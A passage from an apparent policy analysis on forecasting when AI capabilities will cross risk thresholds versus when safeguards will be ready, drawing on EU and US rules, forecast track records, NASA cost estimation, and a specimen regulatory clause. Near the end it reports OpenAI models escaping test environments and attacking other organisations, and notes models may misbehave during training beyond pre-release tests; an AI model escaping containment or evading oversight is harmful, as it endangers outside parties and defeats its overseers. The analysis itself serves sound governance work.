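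The AI Office is nevertheless well placed to check forecasts. Signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks within five business days of approving them, and must record the date and reason for every change. If the office keeps the old versions, it can compare several companies' forecasts with what happened.

The public may never see those forecasts. A signatory has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It can also remove sensitive commercial information, and a company could easily argue that this includes the expected date of its next big advance. In May 2026 OpenAI published such a summary, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its framework under Californian law. Google DeepMind's public framework gives no rate of progress, and Anthropic's roadmap gave only a loosely worded date of early 2027.

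### No matching date for safeguards

The code requires developers to describe in general terms which safeguards they would need at each tier. Before releasing a model, they must also outline their plans for developing it over the next six months and any new safeguards they intend to add for more advanced versions. Neither description has to include a completion date or a probability.

Two other provisions come closer to a readiness requirement. At least once a year after releasing a model, a developer must assess whether its framework is adequate. In that assessment, it must identify any safeguards it still needs to comply with the framework, and draw up a plan if it might otherwise fall short. A developer must also act before going any further if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will "soon" become unacceptable.

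A diligent company could meet both provisions by calculating a readiness probability. But the passage does not define "soon", and a company could satisfy the first provision with a plan it has only a 30 per cent chance of completing in time. Samwald and colleagues also let developers phase in security as models become more capable. That is sensible if the security work keeps pace, but the AI Office would need both dates to tell whether it will.

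### California and Washington

California's Senate Bill 53 does not require developers to forecast when a model will reach a threshold, so it is weaker than the European code on this point. Its advantage is that large developers must publish their frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

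California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to be vague, because it is harder to show that a developer failed to act "as appropriate" than that it failed to finish a safeguard by June. Stating the probability of finishing by a date could be legally safer than promising to meet it, since one miss doesn't make an 80 per cent forecast false, but a regulator would have to confirm that it agreed.

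The federal proposals of 2026 are mostly about whether a model is safe enough to release. In September six companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The following month Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A court that has to wait until a risk is imminent would act very late, perhaps long after the time to start building a safeguard.

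### Promises to develop something later

The wording of developers' frameworks would be an obstacle even to a law that required a readiness probability. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI compared twelve of these frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

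Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. They also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance, which often left no defined safeguard to forecast. For the risk of losing control of a model, most described only open research directions.

Stelling and colleagues accept that some of this discretion may be practical while the technology is so uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't explain all the vagueness. A company that combined the best practice from each of the twelve frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, so developers could have been much more specific. The scores are based on what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that was assessed.

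### The virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested a forecast much like those in the European code. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting world events. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

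The institute asked experts to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell back to 0.4 per cent. By these estimates, most of the added risk depended on whether the safeguards were in place when the capability arrived.

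Most of the experts did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The superforecasters' predictions were no more accurate than the experts'.

Models can't have made five years of expected progress in a few months, so the experts had probably underestimated what models could already do. A developer is less likely to make that mistake, because it can run the test on its own models before forecasting. The experts were also forecasting results on a new test, and few of them specialized in AI.

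Developers' thresholds usually describe a model that could help a novice make a weapon, and a high score on a written test does not prove that a model could do this. But *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that by August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each strengthened the safeguards on a new model because they could not rule out that it would help someone create a biological weapon. A company that had relied on the experts and planned to finish its biological safeguards in 2029 would have been about four years late.

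### Test scores and time horizons

Forecasters made a similar mistake in 2021, when the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for a group to predict AI models' scores on four tests. He reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The group expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13 per cent by June 2022. The actual best score was 50 per cent, roughly what they had expected for 2025. On a broad test of knowledge, the best model scored 67.5 per cent against a forecast of 57.1.

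The exception was a robustness test, which measures how well an image classifier withstands deliberate attempts to fool it. The group expected 70.4 per cent and the best system scored 66.6. This was only one test and the miss was small, but many safeguards also have to withstand deliberate attacks. If the pattern is general, a developer could expect capabilities to arrive later than they do and safeguards to be ready sooner than they are, and both errors would make it overestimate its readiness.

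METR's measurements allow a more recent check. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model's horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026 and that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

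Growing from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings. At seven months each, that would have taken 33 months, until December 2027, but it took at most 20. The comparison is rough because METR used new and harder tasks in 2026, but the error is too large to dismiss.

The same error would have affected a real threshold. METR's template suggests stronger safeguards for models that can succeed half the time on machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours. A developer relying on the seven-month trend would have expected its models to reach that threshold in December 2026. If the horizon grew steadily between METR's two measurements, they would have reached it around April, eight months early.

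METR had noticed in 2025 that progress since 2024 looked faster, with a doubling time nearer four months. Extrapolating from that shorter trend would have predicted the date to within about a month. But the trend rested on only a year or so of data, so a careful forecaster could reasonably have preferred the longer one.

A forecast can also go out of date quickly. Signatories of the European code can go up to a year between reviews of their frameworks. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in that time.

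### Forecasts that were too early

People who expect very fast progress have instead overestimated its pace. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research within about two years. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had models scoring 85 per cent on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5 per cent. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, each milestone would take about one and a half times as long to reach.

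In December 2025 the project pushed back its date for fully automated coding by about three years. Eleven months later, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts earlier. All the authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. His median forecast fell from about 26 months away to less than 14, so a developer that had planned around the old date would have lost almost half its remaining time.

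The new forecast relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. Forecasts based on such estimates are sensitive to small errors about the present, as a simple model in the project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) illustrates. Let U be the factor by which AI speeds up coding today. The model assumes that U − 1 grows exponentially until it reaches the level that marks full automation, U*. If U − 1 doubles every D months, the time remaining is

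D × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave a median of 2 for U but treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound. U − 1 is 25 times as large when U is 2 as when it is 1.04, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. With an illustrative D of six months, switching between the two values would move the arrival date by about 28 months.

Other experts expect a much longer wait. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that before 2028 AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, a harder standard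 in most respects.

Neither forecast can be scored yet. The institute's virology panel expected progress far later than it came, and the 2026 panel answered before most of that year's advances, so its dates may well be too late too. But the 2026 panel's milestone requires AI to succeed in every such occupation, and the last few could take much longer than the rest. The project's dates have moved by years in both directions within eighteen months.

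### How wide a range to use

Four of these forecasts can be compared by dividing the actual wait by the expected one.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Actual as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches virologists, experts in early 2025 | 5 years or more | About 3 months | 5% or less |
| 50 per cent on MATH, forecasters in 2021 | About 4 years | About 10 months | About 20% |
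| Time horizon of 27 hours, seven-month trend from March 2025 | 33 months | 20 months at most | About 60% |
| Measured progress in 2025, *AI 2027* | As in the scenario | Slower | About 150% |

In the worked example, the developer's 80 per cent range ran from half its median to double. If ranges like that were accurate, only one capability in ten would arrive in less than half the median time, but two of these four did. Four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and people are more likely to write about a forecast that failed badly. Still, the four cases suggest that the early end of the range is too close to the median.

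A developer forecasting a skill it can already test on its own models should therefore use an 80 per cent range from about a quarter of the median to at least double the median. The lower limit is a judgement. It doesn't cover errors as large as the virology panel's, on the assumption that the developer knows its models' current scores, but it does cover a surprise nearly as large as the one on MATH.

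For a median of 18 months, the range would run from four and a half months to 36. The readiness probability in the worked example would fall from 74 to about 64 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, the developer would need a median of just over four months for the safeguard, instead of eight. Extending the late end of the range from 36 months to 72 would change the readiness probability by less than one percentage point, because the safeguard will almost certainly be finished by then.

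Forecasts need a wider range of dates when the threshold depends on judgement. Anthropic and METR could reasonably have dated the same AI research threshold almost four months apart after it had happened, and a forecast can't be more precise than the dating of the event itself. For milestones as broad as the replacement of most professionals, informed people disagree by more than twenty years. A developer would do better to publish those competing forecasts than to average them into one date.

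Capabilities have tended to arrive earlier than forecast, but the direction of the error depends on who made the forecast. Panels of outside experts and long-run trends gave dates that were too late, while the group best known for expecting rapid progress predicted more progress in 2025 than occurred. A developer that takes its median from a survey of outsiders should probably move it earlier. One that extrapolates from recent results on its own tests has much less reason to shift the median, but it still needs the wider range.

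## How stated probabilities were bent, and what restrained it

Overly narrow ranges make both cost estimates and capability forecasts unreliable, and stated probabilities can lose their meaning in other ways too. How much this happened depended partly on who made the estimate, who checked it and what happened when it was wrong.

| Case | Promise and stated level | Who estimated | Who checked | What followed a miss | Result |
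|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA projects | Cost and date, normally at 70 per cent | Project team | Independent review board | New baseline and more money | Five of the first ten launched projects stayed within cost |
| Webb, SLS and Orion | Cost and date, at 66 per cent for Webb | Project team | Independent reviewers, and GAO afterwards | Later date and more money | All three missed their dates |
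| US Defense Department | Cost, at 80 per cent in the panels' advice but nearer 50 in practice | Military services and CAPE | CAPE | Review and possible cancellation after large cost growth | 22 critical breaches from 2007 to 2013, and few percentages to score |
| Britain | Cost and date, with a target near 50 per cent and a ceiling of up to 90 | Project team | Ministry's approvals board, and the National Audit Office afterwards | New approval, with savings elsewhere | Five of 11 projects with separate date ceilings had passed them by 2009 |
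| Norway | Cost, with a P50 target and a P85 budget | Agency running the project | Outside consortium, before parliament voted | Ministry could release a funded reserve | 74 per cent stayed within budget |
| Anthropic | Dated safety goals, in words such as "highly confident" | The company | The company | New date, with the original still public | Six of seven closed goals met by its own grading, one after a postponement |

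Norway came closest to its stated level, with help from outside reviewers and familiar kinds of project.

### Choosing the answer first

The NASA teams that started with a budget and used the simulation to justify it could do so without falsifying anything obvious. Suppose headquarters offers a team $100 million, and an estimator puts the median cost at $90 million and the P90 at $135 million. On a lognormal model, the team has a 63 per cent chance of staying within the offer. If the estimator lowers the P90 to $116 million and changes nothing else, the chance rises to 70 per cent and the project qualifies. The estimator may have learned something that justifies the lower figure, or may have chosen it to reach 70 per cent. A log of changes would help a reviewer tell which, but NASA declined to require one.

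Teams can also change the baseline. Managers need a new plan when the old one has failed, but measuring the result only against the new plan makes the record look better than it is, as with the Mars Science Laboratory. Butts and Linton (2009), in *The Joint Confidence Level Paradox*, complained that NASA habitually calculated growth this way and that many projects hid their first estimates. The Nunn-McCurdy test against the original baseline and Anthropic's archive of its first goals make the practice easier to spot.

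A third way to keep a promise is to change what counts as finished. Britain brought the Sting Ray torpedo programme back under its cost ceiling partly by buying fewer torpedoes, and Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before declaring that it had met it. Both could be reasonable decisions, but neither is evidence that the original estimate was right. When costs rise, managers also argue that the redesigned project is better than the approved one. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* accepts that this may be true but still counts any cost above the approved budget as an overrun.

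Others share Bitten and Hunt's worry that managers will spend whatever reserve they hold. Butts and Linton describe projects that spent their reserves on "nice to haves" and had nothing left for essentials. Killingsworth (2009) asked a conference of cost estimators how to stop a budget that allowed for every risk from becoming "a new minimum for the program cost". Acquisition Talk's *Why are analysts complicit in cost and schedule growth?* (2020) adds that a central reserve can make it easier to keep funding programmes that should have been cancelled early.

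Christian Smart, a former head of cost estimating at the US Missile Defense Agency, thinks NASA's practice of holding part of the reserve at headquarters works better than what most of the Defense Department does. He warns in Acquisition Talk's *Transcripts* (2020) that idle money tempts members of Congress, who want it to go to companies in their districts, and that a reserve set at 70 per cent still ignores the most extreme risks. An AI developer might likewise be tempted to use up a reserve of time, although spending a spare month on extra safeguard tests would not necessarily waste it.

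### Ranges that were too narrow

The best evidence on narrow ranges comes from *Covered with Oil* (Smart, 2011), which compares old cost-risk curves with what the projects finally cost. A cost-risk curve plots each possible cost against the estimated chance of not exceeding it. In a passage that Acquisition Talk quotes, Smart reports that the final cost was above the 90th percentile in eight of ten projects, when accurate curves would put about one in ten there. If the curves had been accurate and the projects independent, the chance of eight or more such results would have been less than one in two million, so ordinary bad luck is not a serious explanation. Ten is still a small sample, and Smart may have chosen projects that were known to have gone badly.

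*Enhancing Risk Calibration Methods* (Smart, 2018) describes two cases. The first is the Tethered Satellite System, an American and Italian project to fly a satellite on a long cable from the Space Shuttle. Analysts simulated its cost in 1981 and 1982, when it was still a concept. The final cost was more than four times the initial budget and well above the highest cost in either simulation. The analysts had used narrow ranges for their inputs, treated the costs of different parts as unrelated and ignored possible errors in the cost model itself.

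Better methods did not solve the problem. Smart was on a team that analysed part of NASA's Constellation programme from 2006 to 2009. The team allowed for related costs and errors in the model, and asked the project's engineers how uncertain each input was. By spring 2009 the budget was 75 per cent above the median of the team's 2006 curve. In his slides, Smart adds that it was above the 95th percentile of each of the first four curves.

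The team's curves had a standard deviation of about 20 per cent of the mean. A lognormal curve that wide gives about a 0.2 per cent chance that the cost will be more than 75 per cent above the median. Smart's review of past growth suggests a standard deviation of about 50 per cent for a project starting development. That would raise the chance to 12 per cent, so the same budget would have been much less surprising.

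Smart also found that the curves tend to start narrow, widen until the detailed design is nearly complete, and narrow again only towards the end, although people usually expect uncertainty to shrink as engineers learn more. The curves start narrow because the team doesn't yet know what could go wrong. An AI developer that stated a readiness probability two years ahead would be estimating at the stage when, in Smart's experience, analysts most understate the risk.

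Butts and Linton, who both worked on NASA's estimates, reached a similar view from the agency's history. They compared the first and latest available cost estimates for 96 NASA projects. Cost growth averaged 93 per cent, with a median of 51 per cent. Costs grew by at least about 135 per cent in a quarter of the projects and about 260 per cent in a tenth. They thought even these figures were probably too low, because many of the projects were unfinished.

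Other samples show less growth but the same pattern of a moderate median and a long tail. In Smart's set of 289 NASA and defence programmes, costs grew by 52 per cent on average, with a median of 29 per cent. They at least doubled in 47 programmes and came in under budget in another 47. Prince (2017), in *Being Certain about Uncertainty, Part 1*, found that 19 of 158 NASA projects more than doubled in cost and 24 had no cost growth, so a typical NASA estimate had about a 15 per cent chance of being enough. The samples overlap, and Butts and Linton's average is probably high partly because they used the earliest estimate as the starting point.

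Butts and Linton blamed much of the growth on risks that teams had left out, including strikes, hurricanes, accidents and budget cuts. Any one of these is unlikely, but a ten-year project will probably experience at least one. Some people in NASA argued against modelling such events because they had not happened recently. The Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2 project left out a much more obvious risk, the failure of its rocket.

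A team can also state a probability for only the easier part of the work. In 2006 NASA was 65 per cent confident that $31.2 billion would pay for the work until 2011 on its plans to return to the Moon. It gave no confidence level for the years after 2011, when it would face most of the cost risk. A developer could do the same by giving a high probability for finishing a filter and leaving out the probability for testing it.

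Some records are better. *Evolution of Risk-Based Cost and Schedule Estimates for North American Infrastructure Projects* followed 41 projects through repeated assessments. On average, the upper-percentile estimates fell over time while the base estimates without contingency rose, as expected if the first ranges were wide enough. However, the projects had fairly stable scope, and all used a consistent method.

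The results of the 13 NASA missions are also encouraging, since on average they finished slightly under their cost commitments. Prince (2018), in *Programmatic Risk Analysis and the Joint Confidence Level*, shows that NASA had set those commitments an average of 27 per cent above earlier estimates, and costs eventually grew by a similar 24 per cent. Seven of the 13 missions stayed within their commitments. About nine should have at 70 per cent confidence, but luck could explain a shortfall that small.

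### Honest optimism and salesmanship

Researchers who study failed projects distinguish optimism bias from strategic misrepresentation. Optimism bias is a sincere expectation that things will go better than they usually do. Strategic misrepresentation is submitting a figure one knows or suspects is wrong, usually to win approval. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) treats them as separate models of why projects disappoint.

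Better data and regular feedback can help an honest estimator, but they won't stop a manager who needs a low figure to get the project approved. Stopping that manager takes an outside reviewer or a penalty.

Butts and Linton quote Michael Griffin, a former NASA administrator, as saying that scientists "tend to downplay costs early" to make a project look cheaper than its rivals. Once NASA has committed to a project, it usually spends more instead of cancelling. Prince describes a subtler pressure from customers, who might ask an analyst to remove a frightening figure at the top of a model's range, such as a 95th percentile three times the basic estimate. The analyst can usually find a technical reason to do so.

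But much of the error looks unintentional. Prince recalls showing senior NASA managers an updated risk analysis after two more weeks of study. The most senior manager asked why the confidence levels had not risen, since the team had had longer to think. He had confused how well the team understood its estimate with how likely the project was to stay within it. Prince also found that many of his staff could do the calculations but had no way to tell whether the results were good.

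An estimator can produce an optimistic total without being optimistic about any part. *The Quantitative Risk Management Imperative* (Smart, 2020) gives an example of a project with six parts, each more likely to run far over its expected cost than far under it. The sum of the six median costs has only a 20 per cent chance of covering the project's cost.

In *Being Certain About Uncertainty*, Prince and Smart describe how an ethical manager can reach the same result as a dishonest one. To fit a project into its budget, the manager looks for savings, such as reusing an existing design, and each saving adds an assumption. If a plan relies on ten independent assumptions that are each 90 per cent likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is about 35 per cent. The Hubble Space Telescope relied on, among other things, existing hardware that proved unsuitable and weight margins that disappeared.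 Its development cost grew by 274 per cent.

A cost overrun doesn't show whether the original estimate was an honest mistake or a deliberate distortion, and most projects probably contain some of both. The virology panel's members had no project to sell, yet they still predicted that a capability would arrive years later than it did. An AI developer estimating its own readiness has the same human limitations, and it also has a product to sell. Because a low probability of readiness would be an argument for slowing down, the developer has a commercial incentive to state a high one.

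### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting addresses both problems by relying less on what the team believes about its own project. It works in three steps:

1. The forecaster collects completed projects similar to the new one.
2. For each, the forecaster divides the final cost or duration by the original estimate, and arranges the results in order.
3. The forecaster picks the percentile that gives the desired level of confidence and multiplies the new estimate by it.

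In Prince's 158 projects, for example, the median cost growth was about 30 per cent, and costs grew by about 50 per cent or less in 70 per cent of projects. If a NASA team estimates $100 million, the method gives a P50 of $130 million and a P70 of $150 million. No one has to predict which strike or failed test will use up the extra money, because the final costs of past projects already include the cost of such problems.

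Smart tried a version of this on his Constellation project, using only the initial estimate and the historical record of cost growth and ignoring the engineers' detailed inputs. The resulting curve put the spring 2009 budget just below the 80th percentile, so it did much better than the elaborate simulations. But he drew the curve after the event and tested it on only one project, which isn't enough to validate the method.

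There is little broader evidence. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?* examined road projects in an Australian state whose road authority combined reference-class forecasting with a fixed contingency. Average accuracy compared favourably with historical results from other infrastructure projects. This is encouraging, but the comparison is between different sets of projects, and the study notes that there is little evidence on the method's accuracy.

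The main practical difficulty is finding enough similar projects. *The predictive validity and performance drivers of risk-based estimating* points out that a database can take a very long time to build, rare projects such as nuclear plants may never provide a large enough sample, and companies may refuse to share their figures. Choosing which class of projects to compare against also takes judgement. Butts and Linton illustrate this by averaging the fastest times for the 100 metres and the marathon, which gives 3,752 seconds, a useless prediction for either race. A manager who dislikes a forecast can argue that the project belongs in a different class, one that gives a more favourable result.

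A team can also game a fixed correction. If everyone knows that headquarters will add 50 per cent, a team that wants $100 million can submit an estimate of $67 million. The method therefore works best when the outsiders who apply the correction also examine the estimate.

AI developers have few past cases to use as a reference class. Anthropic's seven months from a published plan to active ASL-3 safeguards is one incomplete data point. Developers could also draw on related work, such as how long secure data centres or large software projects took compared with their plans. For capabilities, the four forecasts compared earlier can serve as a rough reference class. These are poor substitutes for data on a hundred finished safeguards, but developers can at least check their own estimates against them.

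### Scoring the claims

The other way to keep estimators honest is to score their claims afterwards. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which forecasters can expect their best score only by stating the probability they really believe. The best known is the Brier score. Write the claim as a number p between 0 and 1, and the outcome as 1 if the safeguard was ready in time and 0 if it was late. The score is

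(p − outcome)²

and lower is better. A developer that claims 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the safeguard is ready and 0.64 if it is late.

Suppose the developer's engineers privately put the chance at 60 per cent. If the company claims 80, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64, or 0.28. If it claims 60, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. In general, if the true belief is q, the expected score is

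q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The company's stated probability doesn't affect the first term. The second term is the penalty for misstatement, and it is zero only when p equals q.

Some reasonable-looking scoring formulas reward a company for misstating its confidence. If the score were the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with lower scores better, a company that was 60 per cent confident would do best by claiming to be certain. Its expected score would be 0.40, compared with 0.48 for honestly stating 60 per cent.

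A scoring rule has no force unless somebody attaches a consequence to the score, since a penalty of 0.04 means nothing to a company that may gain billions from an early launch. It also takes many claims to separate skill from luck. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a developer's 80 per cent claims really come true only 60 per cent of the time. The auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly accusing an accurate developer, and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching an overconfident one. The usual approximation for the number of claims needed is

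n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]²

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. The result is 28.6, so the auditor needs about 29 claims whose outcomes are known. If 19 or fewer came true, the auditor would conclude that the developer was overconfident.

A developer might make five such claims a year, so the auditor would wait almost six years, and by then the people, methods and models would all have changed. After the first year, the auditor could accuse the developer only if at most one of the five claims had come true. That would catch the overconfident developer about 9 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent. If several safeguards share one capability threshold, they may all be late together, and the auditor learns less from each.

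Gross overconfidence is easier to catch. If a developer's 80 per cent claims came true only 30 per cent of the time, an auditor who checked seven of them would have an 87 per cent chance of detecting the overconfidence, with a 3 per cent risk of wrongly accusing an accurate developer. The errors in Smart's ten projects were about that large. A short record could therefore identify a developer whose figures are nearly worthless, but it couldn't distinguish a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

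### A spacecraft waits for its builders

NASA could delay a launch until the spacecraft was ready. Webb's delays raised its cost and took away observing time, but the telescope was finished when it launched. An AI capability can arrive before its safeguard, either because the developer's own research goes faster than expected or because a rival develops it first. The developer can spend more to finish the safeguard afterwards, but that can't undo a theft or an attack in the meantime.

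Unlike a defence ministry facing a foreign missile, a developer can delay the capability it is preparing for by slowing its own work, as Anthropic did when it postponed pretraining. This is a good way to keep a promise, but it complicates scoring. A developer that put 90 per cent on having safeguards ready in time, and then had to halt training for three months to make that happen, would get an excellent Brier score for a poor forecast.

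Government projects were also easier to grade. Everyone agrees on the day a rocket launched, and the British auditors could compare an aircraft's in-service date with a written figure. It is harder to say when a capability threshold was crossed, as Anthropic's AI research threshold showed, and people can disagree just as much about when a safeguard is working. If engineers finished a safeguard between two plausible crossing dates, one grader would record a success and another a failure.

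## What a readiness requirement would have to say

Graders will keep disagreeing about whether a safeguard was late unless a rule sets out in advance how to decide when the capability arrived and when the safeguard was ready. No published proposal appears to combine such a rule with a request for the developer's probability of being ready in time, but several include some of these elements.

The closest match to such a requirement is one of the criteria that Stelling and colleagues used to score twelve companies' frameworks. It covers assurance processes, which are ways of showing that a model capable of causing harm would not do so. Under this criterion, a developer whose methods are not yet good enough should state the capability at which it will need better ones, explain why it expects to have them by then, and set technical milestones with dates that match the forecast growth in capability.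 The criterion lacks only a stated probability that the methods will be ready in time. Four companies scored 25 per cent on it, four scored 10 per cent and four scored zero.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), the source of many of those criteria, pairs each capability threshold with a measurable target for safeguards. It also assigns probabilities to the steps that lead to harm, but these are used to estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place, not the chance that the safeguards will be ready on time. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) discusses telling outsiders, before training starts, how capable a model is expected to be and whether it is likely to cross a risk threshold.

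In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" on AI development. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). The proposal has a threshold, a safeguard and a stop, but no forecast of when developers would reach the limit or the milestone.

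### Defining the threshold and the safeguard

Much also depends on the choice of test. Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's do, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter, raised the more serious problem that a developer could probably worsen a model's perplexity on purpose while barely reducing the capabilities that matter.

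A clause should therefore name a test of the dangerous skill itself, or of skills that a model must have first. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) favours standard measures of such precursor skills, which would also let outsiders compare developers. The clause has to cover unreleased models and set a testing schedule, because developers can only tell that a model crossed a threshold at some point between two tests. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models the lag before testers notice that a model has passed a threshold. It warns that the lag may be large where testing has been limited, and advises a cautious government in that situation to test for problems beyond those already reported.

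The safeguard needs an equally definite test. Meta writes that it would develop or deploy a dangerous model when safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated". That order is sensible, but a forecaster also has to know what result would count as validation. Security for model weights is the easiest place to start. Stelling and colleagues found that a company that combined the best practice in all twelve frameworks would score 74 per cent for its measures to protect the weights and only 40 per cent for those against misuse.

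For more distant thresholds, nobody may know yet which safeguard to test, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges. In that case, a developer should record that it has no defined safeguard, so that nobody mistakes a blank entry for a low risk.

### Forecasts from two estimators

The developer would forecast both dates and state the probability that every required safeguard will be ready in time.

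Someone outside the company should make the same forecasts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees told top executives that security was inadequate. The executives replied that tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The two employees knew the relevant facts but had no power over the schedule, and a forecaster employed by the company would be in much the same position.

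The frameworks offer little protection against this. None of the twelve companies earned credit for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Norway's method of having ministries commission the reviewers is a better model. The outside estimator should also submit a forecast before seeing the developer's, because people who have seen a figure tend to stay close to it.

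### Updates and records

Updating forecasts annually would be too slow. In the scenario that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) takes from the AI Futures Project, AI advances from fully automated coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with half of that progress in the last three months, so a three-month-old forecast could predate half the progress. These numbers only illustrate one group's judgements, but they are a good reason to require updates after any surprising result as well as on fixed dates.

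The forecasts, their inputs and the reasons for every change should go into a record that the developer cannot edit. NASA refused to keep such a log, but the idea has a precedent in AI development. OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026, call for tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do in training and tests.

### When the probability is too low

Putting more people or computing power into the safeguard is the obvious first response, but the returns diminish. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, half the baseline speed of learning about safety is fixed, and the other half grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it. Twenty times the computing power therefore makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast.

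The developer can also slow its capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) measures progress by accumulated research capacity, which grows more slowly when research gets a smaller share of compute. In its scenario, halving research delays completion by 4.1 months. Stein-Perlman's objection to limits on training applies here too. Researchers would keep finding better methods during a slowdown, so the next model could make up some of the lost time at once.

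*Beware delaying public deployment* warns that withholding the finished model is the weakest response unless the developer also delays development and internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that tests before release cannot catch a model that misbehaves during training.

### A specimen clause

The following clause covers one threshold, a model's ability to break into computer networks, and one safeguard, security for the model's weights.

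1. A model reaches the threshold when it takes control of a defended test network, without human help, in at least five of ten attempts. An outside evaluator tests the developer's strongest model every month, whether or not the developer has released it.
2. The security is ready when a hired team has tried for eight weeks to copy the weights and failed, and an outside reviewer has accepted the team's report.
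3. For each of these events, the developer states the dates by which it sees a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. It also states the resulting probability that the security will be ready first.
4. The regulator appoints an estimator, who sees the same evidence and makes separate forecasts before seeing the developer's. The lower of the two probabilities counts.
5. The developer and the estimator update their forecasts every three months, and within 14 days of a major new model, a missed milestone or a jump in test scores.
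6. The regulator keeps every forecast with its inputs and reasons. Nobody may alter an entry, and the regulator always scores the first forecast as well as the latest.
7. If the probability is below 90 per cent, the developer has 30 days to adopt a plan that restores it. It may not start a larger training run until the probability is back at 90 per cent.
8. If a model reaches the threshold before the security is ready, the developer stops training and using it, and stores the weights offline. For scoring, a safeguard that needed a halt counts as late.

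Suppose an invented company, Alder, works under this clause. It expects to reach the threshold in 20 months (80 per cent range of 10 to 40) and to finish the security work in 10 months (range of about 7 to 15). Having seen capabilities arrive early and security projects finish late, the estimator forecasts 18 months for the threshold (range of 6 to 54) and 12 months for the security work (range of 8 to 18).

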